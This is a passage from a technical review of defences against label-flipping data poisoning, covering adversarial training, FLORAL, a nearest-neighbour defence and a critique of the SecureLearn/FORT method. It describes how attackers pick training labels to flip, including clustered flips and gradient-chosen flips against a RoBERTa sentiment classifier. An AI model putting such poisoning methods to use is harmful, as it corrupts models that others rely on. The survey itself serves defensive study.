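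They then falsified between 10% and 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They either chose the false labels at random or used pair flipping, in which every mislabelled example of a class gets the label of the same neighbouring class. On CIFAR-10 they trained ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with a perturbation budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

By the end of ordinary training, the network fitted the false labels as well as the correct ones. Its test accuracy rose at first and then fell, and it fell further when more labels were false. The adversarially trained network fitted far fewer of the false labels, and its test accuracy showed no obvious decline. On MNIST it did about as well as it would have without false labels, but on CIFAR-10 the false labels still lowered its accuracy. Networks of other sizes, from ResNet-10 to a much larger Wide-ResNet, showed the same general pattern.

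Zhu and colleagues attribute this to smoothing. Most examples are correctly labelled, and training on their perturbed versions makes the network's output nearly constant around them, which leaves little room for islands around the mislabelled ones. To check this on CIFAR-10, they sampled 100 points around each mislabelled image and measured how uncertain each network's predictions were. The adversarially trained network remained uncertain, while the ordinary one became confident after about 60 epochs.

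Adversarially trained networks fitted fewer false labels under pair flipping than under random flipping. The simple majority argument implies the opposite, because pair flipping gives all the mislabelled images in a class the same false label. A possible reason is that Zhu and colleagues chose the images to mislabel at random in both versions, so even at a 40% rate the correct label probably kept its majority in most regions. An attacker who picks the images can create a local majority of false labels with far fewer flips.

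Adversarial training also does not force a network to ignore false labels. Dong (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, showed that deep networks have enough capacity to memorise adversarial examples with completely random labels, although some versions of adversarial training fail to converge on them. This would be impossible if the neighbourhoods of real images overlapped as they do in the example with a budget of 1.2. Smoothing therefore tends to happen during training but is not guaranteed. It may also weaken as training continues, since *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* links label noise to changes in test performance that appear only in longer training.

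Other researchers doubt that mislabelled examples should receive the usual perturbation. *Combining Adversaries with Antiadversaries in Training* suggests perturbing them in the opposite direction, which lowers their loss and so reduces their influence. Doing so requires a way to tell which examples are mislabelled.

Zhu and colleagues propose counting the PGD steps needed to change the network's prediction away from the given label. Mislabelled images need few steps or none. With 40% pair flipping on CIFAR-10, this count separated false labels from correct ones much better than the loss did. But correctly labelled images with unusual shapes or confusing backgrounds also have low counts, so a filter based on the count could discard rare examples. Yin and colleagues found that images with backdoor triggers took more steps than clean ones, so a defender who removes only the images with low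 counts would miss many backdoor images.

### How FLORAL perturbs labels

A defender can also imitate the label-flipping attacker. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022) had already argued in *NoiLin* that adding false labels can improve adversarial training against evasion. Bal and colleagues apply a similar idea to poisoning in *Adversarial Training For Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*. Their method, FLORAL (Flipping Labels for Adversarial Learning), leaves the inputs unchanged and flips the labels of influential training examples in each round.

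FLORAL trains a support vector machine, or SVM, a classifier that compares each new input with stored training examples. For two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, it predicts

$$f(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_j \lambda_j\,y_j\,k(x,x_j)+b\Big)$$

The kernel $k$ measures similarity and is close to 1 for nearly identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. The weight $\lambda_j$ sets how much example $j$ counts, and $b$ is a constant. The examples with positive weights, called support vectors, determine where the boundary lies.

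Bal and colleagues considered the obvious min-max version, in which the attacker flips whichever labels raise the loss most, and rejected it. Such an attacker would choose the examples farthest from the boundary, whose false labels are easy to spot. Flipping the support vectors should do more damage. They therefore set up a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The model leads by fixing its weights, and the simulated attacker follows by flipping the labels of the $k$ examples with the largest weights. Since the attacker maximises the total weight of the flipped examples while the model minimises its own training objective, the game isn't zero-sum. With $\tilde y$ for the labels after the flips, the model solves

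$$\min_\lambda\;\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\lambda_j\,\tilde y_i\tilde y_j\,k(x_i,x_j)-\sum_i\lambda_i\quad\text{where}\quad\sum_i\tilde y_i\lambda_i=0,\;\;0\le\lambda_i\le c$$

The limit $c$ prevents any single example from dominating. One round of training runs as follows:

1. Rank the training examples by their current weights and take the top $B$. In the main experiments $B$ is $2k$.
2. Choose $k$ of these at random and flip their labels.
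3. Compute the gradient of the objective under the flipped labels, which for example $i$ is $\tilde y_i\sum_j\lambda_j\tilde y_j k(x_i,x_j)-1$, and take a step that lowers the objective.
4. Project the weights back to values that satisfy the two constraints.

Suppose a support vector has weight 0.4 and a similarity of 0.5 to a neighbour of the same class. With its correct label, the support vector adds 0.2 to the evidence for the neighbour's label, and after a flip it subtracts 0.2. The flip therefore lowers the neighbour's gradient by 0.4, so the update gives the neighbour more weight than it would have without the flip. Over many rounds, this probably makes the classifier rely on more examples and less on any one of them.

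Bal and colleagues prove that the weights converge to an equilibrium of the game if they start close enough to it and the steps are small enough. The theorem doesn't give a bound on how much accuracy an attacker can destroy.

If the training data already contain false labels, some of the simulated flips restore the true ones. On a small synthetic data set, FLORAL undid 25% to 35% of the original attack this way. This benefit depends heavily on the number of classes. With two classes, flipping a false label always restores the true one, but with ten, a flip to a random other class would do so only one time in nine.

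### Tests on two small data sets

Bal and colleagues used 500 training points from Moon, a synthetic data set of points in a plane, and the images of 1s and 7s from MNIST. The table shows the average percentage accuracy over five runs, measured on correctly labelled test data at the end of training. "Ordinary network" is a small neural network with two hidden layers, and the last column shows results for the same network with standard adversarial training using PGD.

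| Data | False labels | FLORAL | Ordinary SVM | Ordinary network | Standard adversarial training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Moon | 0% | 96.6 | 96.8 | 96.0 | 96.4 |
| Moon | 5% | 96.6 | 95.7 | 92.6 | 93.7 |
| Moon | 10% | 90.7 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 85.3 |
| Moon | 15% | 91.7 | 82.3 | 82.6 | 87.1 |
| Moon | 20% | 86.5 | 77.1 | 78.7 | 85.3 |
| Moon | 25% | 76.8 | 71.7 | 64.7 | 65.5 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 0% | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
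| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 5% | 98.4 | 97.4 | 98.2 | 94.9 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 10% | 97.8 | 92.0 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 25% | 83.0 | 74.1 | 73.8 | 75.0 |

FLORAL was the most accurate of the four methods whenever some labels were false, and it lost almost no accuracy on clean data. Its margin over the ordinary SVM ranged from less than one point to more than nine.

Standard adversarial training helped on Moon in most cases, but on MNIST with 5% or 10% false labels, it ended more than three percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network. That seems to contradict the MNIST result of Zhu and colleagues. One difference is that their flips were random, whereas here the attacker chose influential examples. At 10% false labels, both networks reached 98.2% accuracy during training and then declined, which would be expected if they gradually memorised the flips. A defender with trustworthy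 validation data could have stopped training earlier.

Standard adversarial training also had little chance to smooth anything in this comparison, because its budget was 8/255, or about 0.03. That is less than 1% of the range of Moon's features, which run from −2.5 to 2.5, and about a tenth of the budget that Manoj and Blum used on MNIST.

Two choices in the Moon experiment favour FLORAL. Bal and colleagues tried several values of $k$ and reported the best one. They also created the false labels by flipping the labels of the examples farthest from a linear classifier's boundary, which is close to the attack they had dismissed as easy to spot. They also tested three published label attacks. With 25% false labels, FLORAL did best against two of them. Against the third, LFA, it scored 90.3%, slightly behind the 90.6% of a method that relabels examples according to their nearest neighbours. The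 same relabelling method led by 95.4% to 90.2% against a weaker 10% attack called alfa.

### Sentiment analysis with RoBERTa

The largest experiment used IMDB film reviews, which the classifier had to label as positive or negative. Bal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and extracted 768 features for each review from its last layer. They then trained FLORAL and an ordinary SVM on these features from 20,000 reviews. The attacker used a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on clean data to find the examples with the largest loss gradients, then flipped their labels. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

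| False labels | FLORAL | Ordinary SVM | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 91.1 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| 10% | 90.4 | 90.4 | 90.3 |
| 25% | 89.0 | 88.9 | 86.1 |
| 30% | 88.0 | 87.9 | 83.6 |
| 35% | 87.1 | 86.6 | 80.5 |
| 40% | 86.4 | 85.8 | 77.2 |

FLORAL's lead over RoBERTa, which Bal and colleagues emphasise, reaches about nine points at 40%. The ordinary SVM, trained without a simulated attacker, achieves all but about half a point of that lead, so most of the protection comes from training an SVM on fixed internal features. Bal and colleagues don't make clear whether the model that supplied those features had been fine-tuned on clean labels. If it had, both SVMs benefited from correct labels that the poisoned RoBERTa never received.

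FLORAL has been tested only on two-class problems. Bal and colleagues describe a multiclass version, which trains one SVM per class to separate that class from all the others. A simulated attacker for each class identifies influential examples, and the algorithm flips the labels of a random selection of them according to a distribution fixed in advance. They report no results for this version, and they don't say how a defender should choose the distribution, which determines how often a flip restores a true label.

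### A nearest-neighbour defence for many classes

In *Adversarial Poisoning Attacks and Defense for General Multi-Class Models*, Tavallali, Behzadan and colleagues (2021) did test label flips with more than two classes, though their defence uses no adversarial training. Their attack resembles the three flips in the example. It divides the data into clusters and, in each cluster it targets, changes just over half the labels to the cluster's rarest one. Flipping 51 labels in a cluster of 100 can make a classifier mislabel all 100. The attack starts with the smallest clusters because they need the fewest flips. These clusters may well contain the rare examples that need few PGD steps, so a filter based on step counts would have difficulty separating poisoned data from unusual but correct data.

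The defence represents the data by a set of labelled centres and classifies each input by the nearest one. Each centre has a radius, and training treats examples outside that radius as suspicious and ignores them. The defence then uses a small validation set with trusted labels, 8% of the size of the training set in the experiments, to decide which centres to remove.

Tavallali and colleagues tested this defence on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing), a set of pen-drawn digits and a set of satellite measurements. It found up to about 70% of the flipped labels and improved accuracy by two to three percentage points over the same model without it. Only 50% to 60% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, so it also discarded many good ones. The comparisons covered trees, SVMs and other traditional classifiers but no neural networks.

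Bal and colleagues later compared FLORAL with this defence on the 1s and 7s of MNIST and reported a large advantage for FLORAL. But in their tests the nearest-neighbour method reached at most 69.2% accuracy even with clean labels, while an ordinary SVM reached 99.2% on the same task. This low accuracy suggests that the settings suited the method badly, so the comparison is weak evidence of which defence handles false labels better.

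## How does feature-oriented adversarial training work in classifiers without gradients?

Most of the defences so far depend on gradients, which decision trees and random forests don't have, so feature-oriented adversarial training (FORT) uses importance scores instead. FORT is the second half of Paracha's defence, SecureLearn, which first cleans the training data and then adds perturbed copies of it.

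### Which gradients are missing

Adversarial training of a neural network uses one gradient to perturb the inputs and another to update the parameters. Trees and forests have neither gradient. Their training algorithms choose each threshold by comparing candidate splits.

Gaussian naive Bayes stores the mean and variance of each feature in each class and uses them to compute class probabilities. Those probabilities vary smoothly with the input, so PGD works against the model. However, training calculates the means and variances in a single step, so there are no partly trained models for the inner attack to target. A defender would have to fit the model, attack it, refit it on the adversarial examples and repeat.

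Paracha objects to gradient-based adversarial training for traditional classifiers without distinguishing between the two gradients, and the objection fully applies only to decision trees and forests.

An attacker can search for harmful changes without using gradients. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for a nearby leaf with a different label, an exact but slow optimisation for two-class ensembles, and an attack that only queries the model's predictions. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026) applies three query-based attacks to random forests and to XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. A defender could use any of these attacks to generate training examples.

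An early attempt at adversarial training for boosted trees added adversarial examples after each new tree. Chen and colleagues report that this helped against changes to a few features but made the model more vulnerable under three other measures of distance. They suggest that the first trees, which were trained without adversarial examples, remained weak points in the ensemble. FORT avoids this problem because it adds its examples before training the final model.

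### The skin-cancer study

Paracha developed FORT partly in response to a test of gradient-based adversarial training on 603 skin-lesion records with 20 features. The four classes were benign, malignant, indeterminate but probably benign, and indeterminate but probably malignant. Paracha trained an SVM, a random forest and a small neural network, and generated adversarial examples using the fast gradient sign method, a one-step version of PGD, with a budget of 0.1.

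The attack, from *Outlier-Oriented Poisoning Attack* (Paracha, Arshad and colleagues, 2024), relabels the examples farthest from the decision boundaries. In this test, it changed 10% of the labels. Paracha concludes that adversarial training protected the neural network but not the SVM or the forest.

The accuracies in the thesis's summary do not match those implied by its counts of misclassified test cases. The table compares the two sets, in per cent.

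| Model | Summary, clean | Summary, poisoned | From counts, clean | From counts, poisoned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SVM | 74.5 | 36.0 | 78.1 | 63.6 |
| Random forest | 80.0 | 58.2 | 78.8 | 48.3 |
| Neural network | 72.0 | 70.1 | 78.1 | 68.2 |

The summary shows the SVM losing the most accuracy and the network losing only two points, whereas the counts show the forest losing the most and the network losing ten. The poisoned SVM has an error rate of 36% by the counts and an accuracy of 36% in the summary, so one figure may have been copied into the wrong place. The counts also list 25 misclassified malignant cases for the poisoned SVM, although the test set contained only 24 malignant cases.

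Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because 115 of the 151 test cases were benign and a model that called every case benign would score 76.2%. According to the counts, both the SVM and the network missed all 24 malignant cases before any poisoning. The network may therefore have lost little accuracy only because it had learned little that the poison could damage.

Paracha did not run the same models without adversarial training, so the study cannot show whether adversarial training helped any of them. It is also unclear how the forest was trained adversarially, because the printed procedure takes its gradient from the weights of a wrapper around each model, and a forest has no such weights. The procedure's loss also omits the correct label, so following its gradient would not necessarily make a misclassification more likely. If the experiments used the procedure as printed, they did not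 test standard adversarial training on any of the three models.

### SecureLearn step by step

SecureLearn runs as follows:

1. Find the seven nearest neighbours of each training example. If one label has at least 40% of their votes, give the example the label with the most votes. Otherwise, keep its existing label.
2. Remove examples whose features lie more than three standard deviations from the mean.
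3. Fit a preliminary model to the cleaned data and compute its feature importance scores.
4. Select examples near the decision boundary.
5. Make a copy of each selected example and shift its features by the FORT formula.
6. Train the final model on the cleaned data and the shifted copies together.

With seven neighbours, a 40% threshold requires three votes. If there are only three classes, some class always gets at least three of the seven votes, so the threshold never prevents relabelling. A correctly labelled example of B with three neighbours from A, two from B and two from C would be relabelled as A. With ten classes, the votes can be split so that no class gets three, and the example keeps its label. Paracha chose 40% after trying thresholds between 30% and 60%.

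Neighbour voting works better against isolated false labels, such as random mistakes, than against concentrated ones. The clustered attack of Tavallali and colleagues changes just over half the labels in a cluster to one class, so the false labels would win many of these votes and could make SecureLearn change the remaining correct labels too.

Removing outliers in step 2 cannot directly detect false labels, because a false label does not change an example's features. All three attacks in Paracha's tests of SecureLearn use false labels, either on existing examples or on added copies of them. Step 2 may catch some outlier-oriented poison, because that attack chooses unusual examples, but it will also discard unusual examples with correct labels.

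The rule is also hard to apply to images, because Paracha does not say how to combine the deviations of many features. If a pixel is either black or white and is white in fewer than 10% of images, every white value lies more than three standard deviations above the pixel's mean. Removing every image in which any pixel exceeds the limit could therefore discard much of a handwritten-digit dataset.

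The thesis also leaves some later steps open. For trees and forests, its algorithm gives the formula for Gini impurity, which measures how mixed the classes are at a point in the tree. Paracha probably scored each feature by the total reduction in impurity from splits on it, which is the usual measure of importance. For naive Bayes and neural networks, the algorithm refers to the highest predicted probability, which is a score for a class rather than a feature.

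The text and a diagram include step 4, but the algorithm itself shifts every example in the cleaned data. The description of FORT also does not define distance from the boundary. In the outlier-oriented attack, Paracha measures this distance in a tree by an example's depth, which can be misleading, as the Iris example below shows.

### The FORT formula

FORT replaces the value $x_i$ of feature $i$ with

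$$x_i' = x_i + c\,\mathrm{sign}(f_i x_i+b),\qquad c=0.01,\quad b=0.001$$

where $f_i$ is the feature's importance. The constant $b$ keeps the value inside the sign function from being zero. Paracha took $c$ from the average perturbation in an earlier paper on deep networks, a setting quite different from trees and tables of measurements.

The FORT formula resembles the fast gradient sign method, which adds $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)$, but uses $f_i x_i+b$ in place of the gradient of the loss. That gradient depends on the label, so if raising a feature makes class A less likely and class B more likely, the gradient method raises it for examples of A and lowers it for examples of B. The FORT formula doesn't use the label or the loss, so it shifts examples with the same measurements in the same way, whatever their classes.

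The consequences described here are inferences from the printed formula. The code that Paracha used could differ from it and overturn them.

Impurity-based importance scores are never negative, and neither are features such as lengths or pixel brightnesses. With such features, $f_i x_i+b$ is always at least 0.001, so its sign is positive and every feature rises by 0.01. The importance scores then have no effect, and a feature with an importance of zero moves as far as the most important one, unless the code separately leaves out unimportant features.

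### An Iris flower

Iris is a standard data set of 150 flowers from three species, and Paracha used it to test SecureLearn. A small example tree in scikit-learn's documentation for *sklearn.tree.export_text* classifies these flowers by petal width alone. It labels a flower setosa if the width is at most 0.80 cm, versicolor if it is between 0.80 and 1.75 cm, and virginica if it is greater. The table shows the FORT shift applied to four possible widths.

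| Petal width (cm) | Predicted species | Width of the copy | Prediction for the copy | Shift needed to change the prediction |
|---:|---|---:|---|---|
| 0.2 | Setosa | 0.21 | Setosa | More than +0.60 |
| 1.0 | Versicolor | 1.01 | Versicolor | −0.20 |
| 1.7 | Versicolor | 1.71 | Versicolor | More than +0.05 |
| 1.8 | Virginica | 1.81 | Virginica | −0.05 |

None of the copies moves to a different leaf. The same would normally be true in a larger tree, because the Iris measurements come in steps of 0.1 cm and tree algorithms usually place a threshold halfway between two neighbouring values. Every threshold is then at least 0.05 cm from any flower's measurement, which is five times the FORT shift. Even a larger shift would move flowers across each threshold from only one side. The flower at 1.8 cm would have to move down to cross, but the formula moves it up.

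The example also shows why depth is a poor measure of distance from the boundary. The flower at 0.2 cm is 0.60 cm from the nearest threshold and reaches its leaf after one comparison. The flower at 1.7 cm is only 0.05 cm from the nearest threshold but reaches its leaf after two, so measuring by depth would wrongly place it farther from the boundary.

Retraining on the copies would change the tree very little. With flowers at 1.70, 1.71, 1.80 and 1.81 cm, the threshold would move from 1.75 to 1.755 cm, which makes no difference to any flower measured in steps of 0.1 cm. The copies also create possible splits between flowers and their own copies, such as at 1.705 cm. If every flower has a copy with the same label, such a split never reduces Gini impurity more than the better of the two splits on either side of those flowers and their copies. The retrained tree should therefore divide the original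 flowers as before, unless ties or rules about minimum leaf size change which split is chosen.

If FORT copies only flowers near the boundary, its main effect is to make the tree count those flowers roughly twice. This could change some splits, but simply duplicating the flowers would do much the same. Copying would also double the weight of any mislabelled flower near the boundary that the cleaning steps had missed.

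### Other scales and other classifiers

The effect of a fixed shift of 0.01 depends on the scale of the features, which Paracha's description of the data sets does not give. The table shows what the formula implies for four possible scales, assuming non-negative importance scores.

| Features | Size of the shift | Direction | Can the copy change leaf? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris in centimetres | A tenth of a measurement step | Up | Normally not |
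| Pixels from 0 to 255 | A hundredth of a brightness level | Up | Normally not |
| Pixels from 0 to 1 | About 2.5 brightness levels | Up | Yes |
| Standardised features | A hundredth of a standard deviation | Up or down | Depends on the spacing of the values |

When pixel values range from 0 to 1, the shift can have some effect. A tree might separate black pixels from the darkest grey ones at a threshold of about 0.002. In the perturbed copy, a black pixel has a value of 0.01 and falls on the other side, so retraining would make the tree less likely to use that threshold. But the perturbation only brightens the whole image uniformly, by about a third of the usual 8/255 and a thirtieth of the 0.3 often used for MNIST. White pixels would also rise to 1.01, because the formula doesn't clip values to the valid range.

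Standardising a feature makes every value below its mean negative. For a feature with an importance of 0.5, the perturbation changes sign at −0.002, so almost every value moves away from the mean. If two classes lie on opposite sides of the mean with the boundary between them, both move away from the boundary. This makes the copies easier to classify, whereas adversarial training is supposed to make them harder to classify.

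With three classes, the result depends on how the classes are ordered along the feature. The mean petal width in Iris is about 1.2 cm, which lies within the range for versicolor. A versicolor flower at 1.0 cm would move down towards setosa, and one at 1.7 cm would move up towards virginica. Copies of setosa would move down and copies of virginica up, mostly away from versicolor. FORT would produce slightly harder examples of the middle class and easier examples of the other two. The shift would be only about 0.008 cm, so even the versicolor copies would normally stay in the same leaf.

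For standardised features, importance affects the direction only by shifting the point at which the sign changes. With an importance of 0.001, that point is one standard deviation below the mean, so a value slightly below the mean moves up instead of down. Importance scores obtained by shuffling a feature can also be negative, which would reverse the direction for some values, but neither effect makes the formula consistently move values in the direction that increases the loss.

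In Gaussian naive Bayes, adding a copy of every example shifted by 0.01 raises each class mean by 0.005 and each variance by 0.000025. For a petal measurement with a standard deviation of 0.2 cm, the variance increases by less than 0.1 per cent.

The change could matter more for images. Some pixels are black in every training image of a class, so their variance is zero, and software adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. With the smoothing setting that Paracha used for naive Bayes in the outlier-oriented attack, this constant is at most about 0.00000000025 for pixel values between 0 and 1. FORT copies would raise the variance at least 100,000-fold, making the model less certain when it rules out the class for an image with ink in such a pixel. This could improve accuracy, but a larger smoothing constant would do the same without any simulated attack.

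For a neural network, adding a copy of every example doubles the number of updates in each pass through the data. Some of the benefit could come from this extra training rather than from the perturbation.

Paracha reports that FORT lowers the false discovery rate in most tests, so the complete procedure may well have useful effects, but the formula gives little reason to attribute them to simulating an attacker. Paracha argues that perturbing examples near the boundary widens the margin between classes. This can happen only if the perturbation moves examples towards the boundary and is large enough to affect the final model.

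### Trees trained against the worst case

Trees do not need a gradient to be trained against harmful perturbations. Chen and colleagues build the search for the worst case into the choice of each split:

$$\max_{j,\,\eta}\;\min_{x_i'\in B(x_i,\epsilon)}\;S\big(j,\eta,\{(x_i',y_i)\}\big)$$

Here $j$ is the feature, $\eta$ is the threshold, and $S$ measures how well the split separates the classes. An ordinary tree algorithm chooses the split with the highest score on the data as given. The robust version assumes that an opponent moves each example by up to ε to lower the score, and chooses the split that scores highest after these moves.

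Only examples within ε of the threshold can change sides. With a budget of 0.1 cm, no Iris flower is close enough to the threshold at 0.80 cm to cross it, so that split keeps its full score. The opponent could move flowers of 1.7 and 1.8 cm across the threshold at 1.75 cm, which would lower that split's score and might lead the algorithm to use another feature. The labels determine which moves do the most harm, and the FORT formula has no equivalent step.

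Finding the exact worst case is slow. If 20 examples are close to a threshold, there are about a million ways to assign them to the two sides, and the algorithm has to consider many thresholds. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues check only four cases: no example moves, all nearby examples go left, all go right, or they all swap sides. They use the lowest of the four scores to estimate the worst case.

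They compared ordinary and robust boosted trees on several data sets with more than two classes. In the table, "change needed" is the average size of the smallest successful evasion their attack found, measured by the largest change to any single feature on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Data set | Classes | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Change needed, ordinary | Change needed, robust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
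| Forest cover types | 7 | 87.7% | 84.7% | 0.061 | 0.081 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 90.3% | 90.3% | 0.049 | 0.156 |
| MNIST | 10 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 0.072 | 0.373 |
| Sensorless drive diagnosis | 11 | 99.7% | 98.7% | 0.023 | 0.035 |

Robust training made evasion harder on all four data sets. The gain was large on the two image collections, without reducing accuracy, but modest on the other two. The measured distances are probably larger than the true ones, because the query-based attack does not always find the smallest successful change. On a two-class version of MNIST, where an exact attack was possible, the robust trees kept their advantage. The average distance fell from 0.168 to 0.064 for the ordinary trees and from 0.406 to 0.315 for the robust ones.

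Later methods made this kind of training faster or more exact. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) introduced GROOT, which scores splits by their worst-case Gini impurity and trains about a hundred times faster than earlier robust methods. GROOT also lets the defender specify what fraction of inputs an attacker is likely to alter. Vos and Verwer (2021), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, turned the min-max problem into a single minimisation that standard solvers can handle. Their comparison with optimal trees showed that the faster split-by-split methods already scored close to the best possible.

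These methods defend against evasion, and Chen and colleagues did not test them on poisoned training data. But the upper bound on clean risk holds for any classifier, including a tree. Robust tree training aims to lower the adversarial risk in that bound, which gives it a theoretical justification as a defence against small changes to correctly labelled training examples. The FORT formula lacks this justification.

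The bound does not cover the attacks in Paracha's tests, which rely on false labels. Robust splitting could still help against some of them, since Chen and colleagues suggest that avoiding thresholds close to many examples may make a tree less sensitive to random noise in the training set. The evidence for this from three small two-class data sets is mixed. Robust single trees were more accurate than ordinary ones on two of the sets, and on one of these accuracy rose from 92.9% to 98.6% on 70 test examples. On the third set, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 68.8%.

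## Do the published results show that feature-oriented adversarial training limits poisoning?

The published results for FORT all seem to come from its inventor. Paracha ran 108 tests of SecureLearn, which cleans the training data before it applies FORT, covering four classifiers, three data sets, three attacks and three poisoning rates. The false discovery rate, the share of predictions of a class that are wrong, was lower with FORT in 99 of them. This is some evidence that SecureLearn as a whole limits the damage from false labels. It is much weaker evidence for FORT, because no test clearly separates its effect from that of the cleaning, and several of the published figures contradict one another.

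### The data sets and the attacks

Paracha trained a random forest, a single decision tree, Gaussian naive Bayes and a simple neural network on Iris, MNIST (70,000 images) and USPS (9,298 digits scanned from post). Paracha left out the skin-lesion records from the earlier study because their classes are very unequal in size. This omission makes the tests easier, since Paracha had found that unequal classes tend to increase the damage from poisoning.

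The attacker controlled between 10% and 20% of the data and knew the data set and the type of classifier, but not its settings. The attacks work as follows:

- Random label poisoning picks examples at random and gives each one the label of another class.
- The subpopulation attack picks a class at random, copies examples from it, gives the copies the label of another class and adds them to the training set.
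- The outlier-oriented attack is the one from the skin-cancer study. It uses a substitute model to find the examples to relabel.

None of the three attacks alters a feature value, although Paracha describes them as covering changed labels, changed features and added examples. The outlier-oriented attack affects the features of a class only indirectly, by giving unusual examples the wrong label. Paracha and colleagues report that, without a defence, this attack at a 15% poisoning level reduced accuracy on Iris by about 12 percentage points for a decision tree and 18 for a random forest. They also report that the damage shrinks as the number of classes grows, but MNIST has hundreds of times as many examples as Iris, so the number of classes may not be the reason.

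The subpopulation attack should be the hardest of the three for SecureLearn because it concentrates false labels in one class. MNIST has about 7,000 images of each digit. If the poisoning rate is a share of the original data, a 20% attack adds about 14,000 mislabelled copies of a single digit, twice the number of correctly labelled ones. The false labels would then win most of the nearest-neighbour votes in the cleaning stage, and the classifier would learn the wrong label for that digit. Recall, the share of a class that the model labels correctly, would be near zero for that digit, so the average over the ten classes could not be much above 90%.

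Yet Paracha reports 97.37% for the neural network in this test. The results are almost the same as for the outlier-oriented attack, although the two attacks choose quite different examples. For the forest on MNIST, recall at the three poisoning rates was 91.34%, 86.61% and 84.38% under one attack and 91.31%, 86.63% and 84.19% under the other. The copies probably came from several classes, or the poisoning rate had a different meaning. Either way, these tests provide little evidence of how SecureLearn would perform against a large, concentrated block of false labels.

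### False discovery rates with and without FORT

The table gives Paracha's false discovery rates when 20% of the data were poisoned. The first number in each pair is the rate without FORT, and the second is the rate with it.

| Classifier | Data | Outlier-oriented | Subpopulation | Random label |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random forest | Iris | 0.19 → 0.13 | 0.21 → 0.07 | 0.27 → 0.07 |
| Random forest | MNIST | 0.21 → 0.16 | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.27 → 0.17 |
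| Random forest | USPS | 0.20 → 0.09 | 0.20 → 0.09 | 0.26 → 0.09 |
| Decision tree | Iris | 0.19 → 0.07 | 0.13 → 0.15 | 0.23 → 0.11 |
| Decision tree | MNIST | 0.26 → 0.23 | 0.26 → 0.23 | 0.33 → 0.24 |
| Decision tree | USPS | 0.27 → 0.20 | 0.26 → 0.19 | 0.34 → 0.22 |
| Naive Bayes | Iris | 0.10 → 0.03 | 0.13 → 0.03 | 0.12 → 0.03 |
| Naive Bayes | MNIST | 0.31 → 0.29 | 0.30 → 0.28 | 0.34 → 0.28 |
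| Naive Bayes | USPS | 0.22 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.19 | 0.24 → 0.20 |
| Neural network | Iris | 0.15 → 0.05 | 0.20 → 0.07 | 0.37 → 0.05 |
| Neural network | MNIST | 0.08 → 0.02 | 0.08 → 0.02 | 0.10 → 0.02 |
| Neural network | USPS | 0.18 → 0.01 | 0.16 → 0.01 | 0.16 → 0.02 |

The neural network improved most. Its average false discovery rate over 27 tests fell from 0.11 to 0.02. The average fell from 0.15 to 0.08 for the forest, from 0.19 to 0.14 for the tree, and from 0.21 to 0.17 for naive Bayes. So the method worked best on the one classifier for which gradient-based adversarial training was already available.

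The rates hardly changed for naive Bayes on the two digit sets. The poison may have caused few errors for a defence to prevent, because without FORT the rate on MNIST under the outlier-oriented attack was 0.30 at 10% poison and 0.31 at 20%. Most of those errors probably come from naive Bayes treating the pixels of each digit as independent. The tables give no false discovery rates for clean data, so one cannot subtract the errors that a classifier would have made without poisoning.

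The rate rose in two tests and stayed the same in seven. Both rises were on Iris, from 0.13 to 0.15 for the tree in the table and from 0.05 to 0.06 for the forest under the outlier-oriented attack at 10%. Neither rise means much, because one more mistake could raise the average rate by 0.02 or 0.03 if the test set had 38 flowers. It would have had that many if a quarter of the flowers were held out, as in Paracha and colleagues' procedure for the outlier-oriented attack. The improvements on Iris call for the same caution, though a fall from 0.37 to 0.05 is too large for one or two flowers to explain. Some Iris entries are 0.0001, which must stand for zero, since a single mistake among so few flowers would give a far higher rate.

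These rates are averages over classes, and Paracha gives none for individual classes, so they could hide an error-specific attack. Paracha also concludes from them that FORT improves "adversarial robustness", but the rates do not measure resistance to evasion because the evaluation does not perturb any test inputs.

### How much of the gain comes from FORT?

The printed FORT formula normally shifts Iris measurements too little to move a flower into a different leaf of a decision tree. Yet the tree's false discovery rate on Iris fell from 0.19 to 0.07 under the outlier-oriented attack. The code may have used a different rule or scaled the features differently, but a simpler explanation is that much of the improvement came from the cleaning.

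The FORT tables do not show whether FORT limits poisoning, because Paracha does not state whether the models without FORT were trained on cleaned data or on the uncleaned poisoned data. If the data were not cleaned, the tables show the combined effect of cleaning and FORT.

A separate table in the thesis, which Paracha presents as a test of the cleaning stage, allows a rough check. It gives recall instead of the false discovery rate. Subtracting the false discovery rate from one gives precision, the share of predictions of a class that are right. With ten classes of similar size, average precision and average recall are often close, since each mistake lowers the recall of one class and the precision of another. The next table compares the two averages for the outlier-oriented attack at 20% poison, in per cent.

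| Classifier and data | Precision without FORT | Precision with FORT | Recall in the cleaning table |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random forest, MNIST | 79 | 84 | 84.2 |
| Random forest, USPS | 80 | 91 | 90.2 |
| Decision tree, MNIST | 74 | 77 | 78.2 |
| Decision tree, USPS | 73 | 80 | 81.0 |
| Neural network, MNIST | 92 | 98 | 97.1 |
| Neural network, USPS | 82 | 99 | 98.4 |
| Naive Bayes, MNIST | 69 | 71 | 57.2 |
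| Naive Bayes, USPS | 78 | 80 | 77.5 |

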